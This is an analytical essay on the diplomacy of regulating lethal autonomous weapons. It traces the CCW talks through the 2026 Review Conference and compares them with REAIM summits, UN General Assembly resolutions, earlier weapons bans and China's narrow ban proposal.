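The CCW is a framework to which the parties add a protocol for each kind of weapon, and each protocol binds only the states that join it. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is often cited as a ban that came before the weapon's first use. It had 111 parties in May 2026, according to the Japanese news article *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Most supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons want another protocol of this kind.

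The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection blocks a proposal. Suppose 127 states want a protocol, one opposes it, and they value the possible outcomes as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Outcome | Value to each supporter | Value to the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Binding protocol | 10 | −10 |
| Voluntary text | 3 | 1 |
| No agreement | 0 | 0 |

The binding protocol would pass in a majority vote. Under consensus, the opponent blocks it without persuading any other state, and all 128 states then adopt a voluntary text because they prefer one to nothing.

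The supporters are in a stronger position if they can write a treaty somewhere else. Suppose such a treaty would be worth 5 to each of them and −4 to the opponent, which would face the stigma of a ban it had rejected. The supporters would then rather leave Geneva than accept the voluntary text. To keep them there, the opponent might accept a weak protocol worth 6 to each of them and −3 to itself. But if the supporters think a treaty without the main military powers would be worth only 2, the voluntary text is enough to make them stay, and they give up a treaty they would otherwise have written elsewhere.

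The two sides can also agree on a text and leave its legal status open, each hoping to win that argument later. This favors opponents of a binding agreement, who lose nothing by waiting because the text remains voluntary until every party agrees to make it binding.

Procedural decisions also require consensus. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* describes the parties' annual meeting in November 2025, at which delegations skipped the general debate and finished in 31 minutes. A majority of the parties may be able to get around a veto by having a conference called under Article 8 of the convention to consider new protocols, a route that Stop Killer Robots (2026) set out in a briefing for governments. However, that conference might well decide by consensus too.

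### From expert meetings to guiding principles

| Date | What the parties agreed | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–2016 | Three informal meetings of experts | None |
| 2016 | A Group of Governmental Experts | None |
| 2019 | Eleven guiding principles | Non-binding |
| 2021 | More meetings, after the group failed to agree on a report | None |
| 2023 | A mandate to formulate "elements of an instrument" | Left open |
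| September 2026 | The elements | Non-binding |
| November 2026 | A mandate to write the instrument | Left open until 2028 |

The first meetings had a mandate only to discuss the questions the new technology raised, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) that followed is open to all the parties, despite its name.

Governments soon disagreed about what the group should produce. In 2017 France and Germany suggested a political declaration, possibly followed by a code of conduct. In 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile called for negotiations on a binding treaty. The parties already had that proposal before them when they adopted eleven guiding principles in 2019.

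According to the eleven principles, international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) applies fully to autonomous weapons. Humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, because accountability cannot pass to a machine, and the weapons should operate within a responsible chain of human command. The principles also call for states to review the legality of new weapons, guard them against hacking and theft, and assess their risks. None of the principles forbids a weapon or a way of using one. The last describes the CCW as an appropriate framework for the subject. Because the CCW decides by consensus, this suited any government that wanted to keep its veto.

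The group was then supposed to develop these ideas for the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021. It couldn't agree on a report, so the chair issued a summary instead, which Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work* (2021) describes. The conference ordered more meetings with no specific goal. UNA-UK, a British group that supports the United Nations, said the result fell "shockingly short" of what was needed and thought a process outside the CCW now looked like the only way forward. The United States had proposed its own non-binding code of conduct that year.

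In 2023 the parties found wording that both supporters and opponents of a treaty could accept. The group was to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its ...". Supporters could read this as the first stage of drafting a treaty, and opponents as a longer list of principles.

### The rolling text

The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, combined the states' proposals into a "rolling text", which he revised after each round of talks. The group spent 30 days of formal meetings on it between 2024 and 2026.

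The GGE on LAWS (lethal autonomous weapons systems) took some of the wording of its *Rolling Text* (2025) from the 2019 guiding principles. The line "IHL applies fully to the development and use of LAWS", where IHL is international humanitarian law, is almost identical to the first principle. The group agreed on the final version of the text on 4 September 2026.

| Guiding principles (2019) | Elements (2026) |
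|---|---|
| Humanitarian law applies fully | The same |
| Accountability cannot pass to a machine | The same |
| A responsible chain of human command and control | The same |
| Interaction between humans and machines should ensure compliance with the law | Control and human judgement are needed for compliance, with suitable limits on the kinds of target and on the scale, duration and area of an operation |
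| Risk assessment and mitigation during design and testing | Steps against biased data and models, and against too much trust in the machine |
| No description of the weapons | A description that excludes cases in which a person chooses the specific target and the moment of attack |

At a preparatory meeting in September, the week after the group finished, India's delegate said that the elements "build upon and concretize" the eleven principles. The quotation comes from the United Nations' automatic transcript of the meeting, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*.

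The new material also resembles the Pentagon's policy, Directive 3000.09, which has a similar rule on the time and area of attacks. The American delegate praised the paragraphs on control and human judgement as critical advances. Governments that have never written such a policy would probably have to do more to meet the elements.

The draft text lost a good deal in its last week. According to Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, two diplomatic sources said that Washington and Moscow had proposed late changes and deletions. Washington had also formally asked at least six governments to back its position on the draft, though one diplomat took this as a sign that Washington was trying to reach consensus. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, reports that Belgium had already warned in March against deleting paragraphs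 in a "consensus spree".

In the UN transcript, Ireland regretted the loss of passages on predictability, reliability and traceability, on ethics, and on new legal reviews of modified weapons. Brazil complained that the final text did not even acknowledge the existing ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. If Brazil is right about the law, some governments refused to repeat in a voluntary text an obligation that already binds them. The American delegate said the group had needed more time on the missing subjects.

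Governments fought hard over a document without legal force, as Shaffer and Pollack's work on soft law predicts. The elements might become the first draft of a protocol, so it made sense for an opponent to weaken them before anyone had decided on their status.

A government would face few consequences for breaking the elements. Some restate law that already binds it, and breaking the others would bring only criticism. Even that criticism might be hard to justify, because Russia maintains that each state should decide for itself what form human control takes.

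### How many states want a treaty?

Published totals differ because they count different things.

| Date | Number of states | What they backed |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 68 | New international law on autonomous weapons |
| September 2025 | 42, including 39 CCW parties | Negotiations based on the rolling text |
| August 2026 | More than 70, including 66 parties | Negotiations based on the rolling text |
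| September 2026 | 47, plus the African parties in a separate statement | Negotiations based on the group's report |
| November 2026 | 98 | A binding instrument, or openness to one |

Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) lists the 42 states that signed it. Three of them, Kiribati, Samoa and Thailand, were observers with no vote in the CCW. The other 39 included France and Germany, and also the Dominican Republic, which had endorsed the American Political Declaration. Neither Britain nor any of the leading opponents of a treaty signed.

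The figure of 98 comes from monitoring by the Stop Killer Robots campaign. The campaign's headline, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, counts all of them as supporters, whereas Jurist, a legal news service, describes them as supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reproduces a Swiss report that nearly 100 countries spoke in favour of negotiating a binding ban. These are probably much the same states, but the sources differ in how much support they attribute to them.

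A government willing to negotiate from the rolling text is not necessarily asking for a treaty, because the text deliberately leaves its own status open. Norway, which helped coordinate the statement of the 47, thought a binding instrument should be an aim but wanted a mandate that also allowed for guidelines. Still, it seems safe to conclude that more than half of the parties wanted negotiations to begin and most of those would have preferred a binding result.

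The 66 parties counted in August were just over half of the 128, which in principle is enough to use Article 8. Of the governments that spoke at the September meeting, only Panama raised that option, and tentatively.

### The Seventh Review Conference

The conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 until the early hours of 21 November. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of the year, but In den Bosch had told Le Poidevin in March that this deadline was unrealistic.

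Four plans for the group's future can be compared through the working papers and final document that 日本時事新聞 summarised.

| Plan | Product | Deadline | Formal meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | A new protocol | Draft for the 2027 annual meeting | 25 days in 2027 |
| Draft mandate in the conference papers | A new protocol | Draft for the 2028 annual meeting | 15 days a year |
| United States | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 days a year |
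| Adopted mandate | A text of undecided status | Report to the 2028 annual meeting | 10 days a year |

The seven states were Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. In their paper of 13 November, they argued that the parties should settle the remaining disagreements during negotiations rather than repeat the same discussions. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, also submitted a paper calling for a binding instrument.

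The American paper, dated 4 November, recommended a non-binding text because governments could revise it as technology and military practice changed, and could apply it without waiting for ratification. These are the standard advantages of informal agreements that Lipson described. But the paper also denied that anyone had shown a need for new legal limits, and it argued that properly used autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians. A government that believes this would have little reason to want a treaty, even if treaties took effect quickly and were easy to amend.

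The proposed timetable doesn't fit well with the argument about speed. A first version in 2029 would have come ten years after the guiding principles. In September the American delegate had said that an instrument would almost certainly require several years and "more annual sessions", yet the November plan kept the existing ten days a year. Both a sincere government and one that hoped to deploy the weapons first could want a slow, careful process for such a technical subject.

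Russia objected to more than the legal form. It told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for any new restriction, that autonomous weapons had large advantages, and that the group should remain a forum for discussion. The conference had trouble starting because of a dispute over the rights of observers. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) attributed the dispute to Moscow, though the final document does not identify who objected. The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, and they could not carry out the formal review of the convention, which is the purpose of such conferences.

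Several European governments had prepared for a compromise. France said in September that the next mandate could be to negotiate, but that it would work towards any mandate everyone could accept. Germany wanted a "meaningful instrument" but did not specify its legal status. Britain asked for a broadly supported way forward that would preserve the consensus. Peru, whose ambassador chaired the committee on the subject, wanted a mandate that allowed real progress but was balanced enough to attract wide backing. Brazil would not accept another mandate merely to deliberate, and Panama said that if the parties repeated the old mandate, they should cut the meetings to five days a year.

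The mandate that the parties adopted requires the group to write an instrument by consensus, again without prejudging its nature. The group will consider how existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, which measures would help states comply, and whether the law needs to be codified and developed further. In its 2028 report, it must recommend a legal form, including whether the parties should adopt the text as a binding protocol. The mandate does not use the word "negotiate". ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story, notes that the parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord.

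The group's deadline comes from the draft mandate for a protocol, and the United States proposed the number of meeting days. The group has 20 days of formal meetings to write a complete instrument and recommend what status it should have, after needing 30 days to agree on the elements.

The Swiss government, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called the outcome a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Both reactions are reasonable. The parties have moved from listing elements to writing an instrument, and the mandate includes a binding protocol as one possible result, but any party can still block that result in 2028.

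A mandate that leaves the legal form open can produce binding law. In 2002 the parties agreed to negotiate an "instrument" on explosive remnants of war, such as unexploded shells, and adopted a binding protocol the following year. In September Norway cited the mandates for those talks as a model for organising the work. However, those mandates did include the word "negotiate", and clearing old shells does not require a military power to give up a weapon it expects to need.

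### Did the voluntary texts help or hinder a treaty?

The shared wording is the best evidence that the principles were a step toward a binding agreement. Three of the eleven principles appear almost unchanged in the elements, which are the starting point for an instrument that could become a protocol. But most of the sentences that were kept restate existing law. A treaty that did only that would change little, and its supporters would still have to win the prohibitions they lost in September. The ICRC wants two prohibitions in particular, one on autonomous weapons that target people and one on those that behave unpredictably.

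The conduct of France and Germany gives this view some further support. They proposed a political declaration in 2017, and eight years later both were ready to negotiate an instrument on the basis of the rolling text. If voluntary options reduced the demand for a treaty, these two governments should have been among the first to lose interest. The number of parties ready to negotiate on that basis also rose from 39 to 66 in less than a year, as the text neared completion. Work on a non-binding document may have made negotiations look more feasible, although campaigning and the growing use of AI in war could also explain the increase.

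One argument that the principles were a substitute for a binding agreement is that agreeing to them let its opponents appear constructive. A government that rejected every proposal would have looked obstructive, but opponents could agree to principles in 2019, and later to elements in 2023 and an instrument of unknown status in 2026. The United States went further in its paper and recommended a non-binding text in place of a protocol. India wanted more time for deliberation and suggested that states use the meetings to compare how they apply the existing principles and elements. Japan had told the UN in 2024 that it preferred effective rules to legally binding ones.

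All this shows that governments used voluntary texts as an alternative to a treaty, but not that a treaty would have passed without them, because its opponents could still have blocked it. Russia's argument that existing law is sufficient doesn't depend on the voluntary principles, and the United States opposed a treaty by 2019. A senior diplomat told Reuters that the American position had hardened during the six months before September 2026, but even a softer position would not have produced a protocol in the CCW while Russia still objected. The chance of a protocol there was probably very small, with or without voluntary texts.

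Opposition that would have blocked a treaty anyway therefore explains the failure in Geneva better than the substitute theory does. But it doesn't explain why the treaty's supporters stayed. UNA-UK expected them to go elsewhere after 2021, and five years later they had not. In the invented example, supporters stay if they value a treaty without the military powers less than a voluntary text, and several governments talk as if they do. Singapore said in September that a binding instrument could hardly be effective without the states with significant capabilities in these weapons. South Africa wanted a clear mandate to negotiate but still warned against moving the talks outside the convention. Russia also called discussing the subject in other forums "counterproductive", though presumably for different reasons.

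These governments might have stayed even if the talks had produced nothing, because they are concerned about who would join a treaty. But each new mandate gives a hesitant government a reason to wait two or three more years. In den Bosch warned in March that some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty if there was no agreement in November. The parties did agree, and a government that now wants to leave would have to explain why it could not wait for the group's recommendation in 2028.

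## The choice of forum: military AI summits and the UN General Assembly

A government that objects to the consensus rule in Geneva can raise autonomous weapons in a forum with different rules. Since 2023 governments have discussed military AI in the UN General Assembly and at the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits, which a small group of states organises outside the UN. A group of governments could also write a treaty among themselves, as coalitions did on landmines and cluster munitions.

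### What each forum can do

| Forum | Who takes part | How it decides | Subject | Possible outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCW | 128 parties decide, others may attend | Consensus | Autonomous weapons | A protocol that binds the states that join it, or a voluntary text |
| General Assembly and its First Committee | All 193 UN members | Majority vote, or two-thirds of the full Assembly on important questions | Any disarmament subject | Non-binding resolutions, which can open treaty negotiations |
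| REAIM | Governments the hosts invite, with companies and researchers | Each government endorses the text or doesn't | All military uses of AI | A voluntary text |
| Independent treaty conference | States that accept its aim | Usually a two-thirds vote | Whatever the organisers choose | A treaty that binds the states that join it |

The General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes on draft resolutions every autumn, and the full Assembly votes on them some weeks later. Computer Weekly notes that only the Security Council's resolutions are binding. But in 2016 the Assembly voted to open negotiations on a treaty banning nuclear weapons, which a UN conference adopted the following year.

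Consensus helps powerful opponents of a treaty most, because less influential states hesitate to alienate important allies by blocking a proposal, as Human Rights Watch argued in 2022. Majority voting helps the treaty's supporters, who outnumber its opponents. A summit by invitation suits its hosts because they can leave out a state likely to obstruct agreement and include the companies that build the technology, but it has no power to make law.

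Governments on both sides therefore favor forums whose rules suit them. Austria wants a treaty and sponsors resolutions on autonomous weapons in the General Assembly, where nobody has a veto. Russia said in June 2026 that any talks on military AI must work by consensus, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain*. Russia proposed holding them in the UN Disarmament Commission, which includes every UN member but decides by consensus. The article suggests that the proposal may be somewhat mischievous, because American objections had already kept the commission from meeting formally that year.

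The United States objects to a UN role in governing AI, which it calls a violation of national sovereignty. It is not simply looking for a veto, since it would have had one in the commission too. It still attends the Geneva talks, perhaps partly because an absent state can't block a protocol.

### The three REAIM summits

| Summit | Text | Endorsers | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
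| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | About 60 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 of 85 countries taking part | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

The Netherlands started the REAIM summits to bring in companies and to cover more than autonomous weapons. The summits cover, for example, programs that recommend targets to a human commander, which the Geneva text's description of autonomous weapons leaves out. The Seoul text set out principles on legal compliance, ethics and safeguards against malfunctions, and the A Coruña text was meant to put such principles into practice.

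Israel also declined to sign in A Coruña. Volpi Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* lists Russia among the states that refused, but the hosts had not invited Russia to any of the summits, because of its invasion of Ukraine.

When the first REAIM text appeared, negotiators in Geneva, though not at the summit, already had a proposal for a binding agreement before them. A government would face very few consequences for breaking any of the three texts, since no outside body checks whether it complies.

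Some governments withheld their signatures without opposing the content. In 2025 the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, asked governments in five regional consultations why they had or hadn't endorsed the earlier texts. Afina reports in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* that many governments that did not endorse the Seoul text kept coming to the consultations. Some had no national policy on military AI yet and felt unable to endorse an international one. Others first saw the text at the summit, too late to get approval at home. Several Latin American governments feared that its mention of nuclear weapons would help to legitimise them. There were also complaints that the West led the initiative.

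These consultations suggest that the number of signatures is a poor measure of how many governments accept the principles. They took place before the A Coruña summit, so they can't explain the fall to 35 signatures there.

Afina also found some effect on national policy. Participants said that the first two REAIM texts had informed their national strategies and their legal reviews of new weapons. Many African strategies on military AI date from 2024 and 2025, and participants gave the 2024 consultations some of the credit. The evidence is modest because officials were describing their own work and two of the summit hosts, South Korea and Spain, funded the study. Still, it is more evidence of an effect on national policy than anyone has presented for the American Political Declaration.

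### When treaty opponents refuse principles too

The American and Chinese refusals in A Coruña count against the theory that military powers use principles as a substitute for a treaty. A government that uses principles to avoid a treaty should be willing to sign them, especially when they have no legal force. The United States, which has long opposed a treaty, endorsed the REAIM texts of 2023 and 2024, which fits the theory, but it did not endorse the 2026 text. By that summer, according to Just Security, it had also suspended work on its own Political Declaration.

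The change of administration in January 2025 better explains why the United States did not sign again than its veto in Geneva does. In its AI strategy for the Pentagon, the new government mocked "utopian idealism", and officials who thought that way had little to gain from a text about responsible AI. The veto may have made voluntary commitments unnecessary, since it gives the United States security similar to that of companies in the model by Maxwell and colleagues, which offer nothing when campaigners have little chance of winning a law. But the United States had the same veto in 2024, when it signed.

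The theory fits the facts better if it is limited to forums where others are proposing a treaty, since that is where a government that wants to avoid one has most reason to offer principles instead. REAIM can't produce a treaty, so an American signature at A Coruña would not have taken the place of one. Nine months later in Geneva, where the alternative was a binding protocol, the United States recommended a non-binding text. But two meetings are not much evidence, and a government that merely wanted as few commitments as possible could have acted the same way.

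China endorsed only the first REAIM text, but it voted for the General Assembly's 2025 resolution on military AI and supports a new UN process. It may object more to a forum it didn't help design than to voluntary principles.

The refusals are also evidence about the value of a signature. In the worked example of a promise of restraint, an opportunist signs whenever being believed is worth more than the penalty for cheating. A refusal can therefore mean that the penalty is high or that being believed is worth almost nothing. The penalty for breaking the REAIM commitments is close to zero, so the two governments probably expected to gain very little from signing. If so, their refusal doesn't show that the text would have restrained them.

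### What the General Assembly has voted for

| Date | Subject | Body | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Autonomous weapons | First Committee | 164 for |
| December 2023 | Autonomous weapons | Full Assembly | 152 for |
| November 2024 | Autonomous weapons | First Committee | 161 for, 3 against, 13 abstaining |
| December 2024 | Autonomous weapons | Full Assembly | 166 for, 3 against, 15 abstaining |
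| November 2025 | Autonomous weapons | First Committee | 156 for, 5 against, 8 abstaining |
| October 2026 | Autonomous weapons | First Committee | 163 for |
| November 2024 | AI in the military domain | First Committee | 165 for, 2 against, 6 abstaining |
| December 2025 | AI in the military domain | Full Assembly | 167 for, 5 against |
| December 2025 | AI in nuclear command | Full Assembly | 118 for, 9 against, 44 abstaining |

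Support for the General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons has stayed at around 160 states since 2023. Human Rights Watch (2024) called the 166 votes of December 2024 a record, and a forum post, *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, compares them with 152 a year earlier. In committee, however, yes votes fell from 164 to 161 between those two years. Five small states that had not voted yes in committee in 2024 did so in the full Assembly a month later, and some of them may have missed the first vote.

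Those votes were not for a treaty. The 2023 resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. The next one arranged talks in New York, the first on the subject to include all states, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*. In 2025 the committee asked the CCW to complete its elements of an instrument, with a view to future negotiations, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The General Assembly could have opened negotiations by majority vote, but its committee sent the question back to the CCW, where any party can block them.

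In the most recent count, 163 states supported the UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). A month later, the same campaign counted only 98 states that backed a binding instrument or were open to one. At least 65 governments therefore voted for the resolution without saying they would accept a treaty.

The General Assembly took up the wider subject of military AI only in 2024, after groups outside the UN had done so, according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain* reports that only Russia and North Korea voted against that year's resolution in committee. A year later, both the United States and Russia opposed the committee's resolutions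 on military AI and on AI in nuclear weapons, according to Klare (2025) in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. In the full Assembly, the nuclear resolution had much weaker support than the one on military AI, with 53 states voting against it or abstaining, by the United Nations' count.

### The June 2026 exchanges

The 2025 resolution on military AI, 80/58, set up three days of informal talks in Geneva. The Netherlands presented the draft with 63 co-sponsors and told the committee that the sponsors did "not presume a fixed endpoint", according to a United Nations transcript. The Netherlands sponsored the resolution with South Korea, its partner in running the REAIM summits, and also chaired the CCW group, so it had a leading role in all three forums.

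The talks took place from 15 to 17 June 2026, without the United States. Participants discussed options ranging from a legal ban on AI in targeting systems to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that they agreed on none of these options and that Russia opposed any binding measure.

Most governments wanted a permanent UN process, and many favoured a working group open to every member. Russia said it could accept talks that worked by consensus and included all the big powers. It called REAIM "destructive" and described it as an attempt by a few countries to impose ready-made solutions on the rest. China supported a new process and criticised the United States, which was absent, for weak oversight of its AI companies.

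Just Security suggests that the sponsors could draw in the United States and Russia by requiring consensus for any outcome. Both governments would then risk less by attending, but treaty supporters would lose the General Assembly's main advantage over the CCW. A working group under this rule might still agree on modest measures to prevent accidents, where rivals' interests overlap, but it would be unlikely to agree on a ban.

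### Landmines and cluster munitions

Governments have twice given up on the CCW and written a treaty elsewhere. In the mid-1990s a CCW review conference tightened the rules on landmines but did not ban them. Seventy-five governments that favoured a ban met in October 1996 in Ottawa, where Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged them to return and sign a treaty by the end of 1997. They agreed on the text in Oslo in September 1997, and 121 states signed it that December.

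The ban on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs, came about in a similar way. States at the CCW's 2006 review conference did not agree to negotiate on these weapons, and on its last day Norway announced a separate process. A conference of 107 states adopted the ban in Dublin in May 2008.

Human Rights Watch, which campaigned for both treaties, credits their success to a shared aim, firm deadlines, openness to outside groups, and the voting rules. The conferences that negotiated them could decide substantive matters by a two-thirds vote. Neither held such a vote, but a delegation that knew it could lose one had a reason to compromise.

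Both coalitions also used voluntary declarations. To take full part in the final talks on landmines, a government had to sign the Brussels Declaration, which committed it to negotiate a treaty by the end of 1997. Other governments could only observe. The cluster munitions talks had a similar entry condition. These declarations helped lead to treaties because they set a treaty as the goal and kept its opponents from weakening the text. The REAIM texts don't commit anyone to negotiate a treaty.

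The usual reply is that such treaties lack the states that matter most. China, Russia and the United States have joined neither ban, and several governments gave the same reason in September 2026 for keeping autonomous weapons in the CCW. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, adds that the CCW is one of the few places where the major powers still discuss arms control, and that an agreement on autonomous weapons without them would have limited effect.

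Supporters answer that a ban can make a weapon disreputable and so influence states that stay out. The bans on landmines and cluster munitions certainly changed what their members did. By 2022 members had destroyed more than 55 million landmines and 99 per cent of the cluster munitions they had declared. Human Rights Watch reported that many states outside the cluster munitions ban were phasing the weapons out.

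The war in Ukraine has weakened this argument. Russia and Ukraine, neither of which had joined the cluster munitions ban, have both used the weapons, and the United States supplied them to Ukraine in 2023. A ban can also become too risky for its members if a dangerous neighbour has not joined. Russia is not a party to the landmine treaty, and in 2025 five of its neighbours, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, gave notice that they were leaving it.

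Autonomous weapons would be harder to stigmatise than landmines. Landmines had already injured civilians in many countries when the campaign to ban them began. A government can also destroy its mines in front of witnesses, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a drone is autonomous.

Still, the two bans suggest that *p*₀, the chance of a treaty without the principles, was higher outside the CCW than in it. Determined coalitions have finished treaties elsewhere within about 15 months, so voluntary texts that persuade governments to stay in Geneva could be displacing an achievable treaty. The CCW parties' guiding principles call the convention "an appropriate framework" for the subject, and Human Rights Watch points out that this wording implies there may be others. Yet when 42 states declared themselves ready to negotiate in September 2025, they specified talks "within the CCW", as quoted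 in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

### Do parallel talks draw attention away from a treaty?

A non-binding process could harm a binding one even if it doesn't change any government's opinion of a treaty. Small foreign ministries have few disarmament specialists, who have less time to prepare for talks in Geneva if they are also drafting comments on a summit text. SIPRI warns that separate forums may also duplicate work or produce conflicting texts. Human Rights Watch fears that voluntary guidelines would legitimise any autonomous weapon that complied with them.

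There is some evidence that the forums compete for staff. In the UNIDIR consultations, a significant number of governments wanted formal talks kept within the UN and put the UN first when money and people were short. But this means REAIM would lose delegates first, while the CCW talks would keep theirs.

The direct burden also appears to be small. In 2026 the CCW group met for ten days and the Review Conference for five, compared with three days for the UN exchanges and two for REAIM. A diplomat who attended everything would have spent three-quarters of the time on the CCW. Preparation adds to the burden, particularly where several ministries must approve an endorsement, but this is also true of a treaty text.

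Support for negotiations in Geneva also grew while the other forums were active. REAIM may have helped a little, if governments that wrote a national policy because of it then found it easier to take a position in Geneva, but nobody has tested this.

The CCW shows the clearest signs of one process holding back another. Just Security reported in the summer of 2026 that many governments wanted to see the result of the CCW's November conference before committing to a new UN process on military AI. Austria was also waiting for the result before deciding whether to seek a new process on autonomous weapons. Because the First Committee meets in October, waiting already meant losing a year. The conference then extended the Geneva talks to 2028, with the United States, Russia and Israel opposed to binding measures, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer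 robots' by 2028* (2026). If the parties receive the group's recommendation at their usual meeting in November 2028, a government that waits for it could not take the matter to the First Committee's regular session until October 2029.

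## China's support for a narrow ban, and how Washington and Beijing read each other

Of the three largest military powers, only China has called for a ban on autonomous weapons. Supporters of a treaty tend to distrust governments that offer principles instead, but a government can also back a treaty to improve its image, especially if the treaty would forbid almost nothing its armed forces want.

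In December 2016 China supported a binding protocol on the use of autonomous weapons, similar to the one on blinding lasers. On 13 April 2018 its delegation in Geneva said it wanted to negotiate a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons. According to *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Kania, 2018), the delegation stressed that the ban would cover only the use of these weapons, so countries could still have developed and stockpiled them. On the same day, the Chinese air force released details of a competition for fully autonomous drone swarms. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) nevertheless counted China among 26 states that backed a ban.

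### Five conditions at once

China had defined the weapons in a paper a few days earlier. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) kept the definition almost unchanged and used it to separate "unacceptable" weapons from acceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon has five basic characteristics:

1. Lethality: it carries enough explosive or other means to kill.
2. Autonomy: no human intervenes or has control at any point in its task.
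3. Impossibility of termination: nobody can stop it once it has started.
4. Indiscriminate killing: it kills and maims whatever the conditions, scenario or target.
5. Evolution: it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

China suggested that governments could consider a legal ban on weapons with "all of the five". The table applies these conditions to four examples.

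| Weapon | Lethal | Autonomous | Unstoppable | Indiscriminate | Evolving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple anti-personnel mine | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Drones that hunt one model of tank, with no way to recall them | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The same drones with an abort signal | Yes | Arguable | No | No | No |
| Drones that attack anything that moves, ignore recall and learn tactics nobody foresaw | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

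Only the last weapon would be illegal. Commanders have little use for it, since it might attack their own troops, and the law of armed conflict already forbids indiscriminate attacks. China would give up almost nothing by accepting this ban. The ban would also be easy to evade, because engineers could make a weapon legal by adding an abort signal or by stopping it from learning in the field. A government could also claim that it had expected whatever the weapon learned.

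The Chinese armed forces have used a much broader definition themselves. Kania quotes their 2011 dictionary of military terms, which describes an AI weapon as one that automatically pursues, distinguishes and destroys enemy targets. A weapon that can distinguish targets does not kill indiscriminately, so the proposed ban would not apply to it.

The 2022 paper also leaves a gap between its "acceptable" and "unacceptable" categories. Humans must always control an acceptable weapon and be able to suspend it at any time. The tank-hunting drones without a recall signal don't meet that requirement, but they aren't "unacceptable" either, because they meet only three of the five conditions. China did not explain what should happen to such weapons, which probably matter most in a war where both sides jam radio links. At the 2022 talks, Canada also worried that the emphasis on lethality could allow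 non-lethal autonomous weapons, Reaching Critical Will reported.

### The case for starting small

China defends a narrow definition by arguing that a broad one would cover more civilian technology and cause more disagreement, making any result less likely. It also warned that a general prohibition could weaken countries' legitimate defences. These are reasonable points in a forum where 128 states must agree.

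The blinding laser protocol offers some support for a narrow ban. It covers weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, which leaves armed forces free to use lasers for other purposes (Creutz, 2026, *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*). Although it is narrow, campaigners cite it as a success. A narrow protocol on autonomous weapons would at least establish in binding law that some of them are unacceptable. The parties could widen it later, as governments did when they followed the vague Vienna Convention on the ozone layer with the Montreal Protocol.

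But a narrow ban that every major power joined might reduce demand for a wider one, as weak industry-wide programmes did in the surveys by Malhotra and colleagues. Kania worries that the ban China supports would be symbolic and would implicitly legitimise every weapon outside it.

A small drafting change would make the proposal much more useful. If the ban covered lethal, autonomous weapons with any one of the other three characteristics, it would apply to the mine and to the drones without a recall signal. China's 2022 paper leaves some room for this change because it encourages governments to develop more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution. But it also says the characteristics are "not limited to" the five listed, so further conditions could make the ban even narrower. China's response to the suggested change would be better evidence of its aims than another general statement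 in favour of a ban.

### China's position by November 2026

China's support for a treaty has become less clear since 2018. Creutz reports that China favours a binding agreement when "conditions are mature", and only after governments agree on what the weapons are and what the rules should cover. In December 2024 it abstained on the General Assembly resolution that noted calls for urgent action on autonomous weapons. China's *Working paper* (2025), submitted to the CCW that November, did not repeat the call for a ban. It described the convention as the most appropriate forum, stressed consensus, and expressed hope for "substantive progress as soon as possible".

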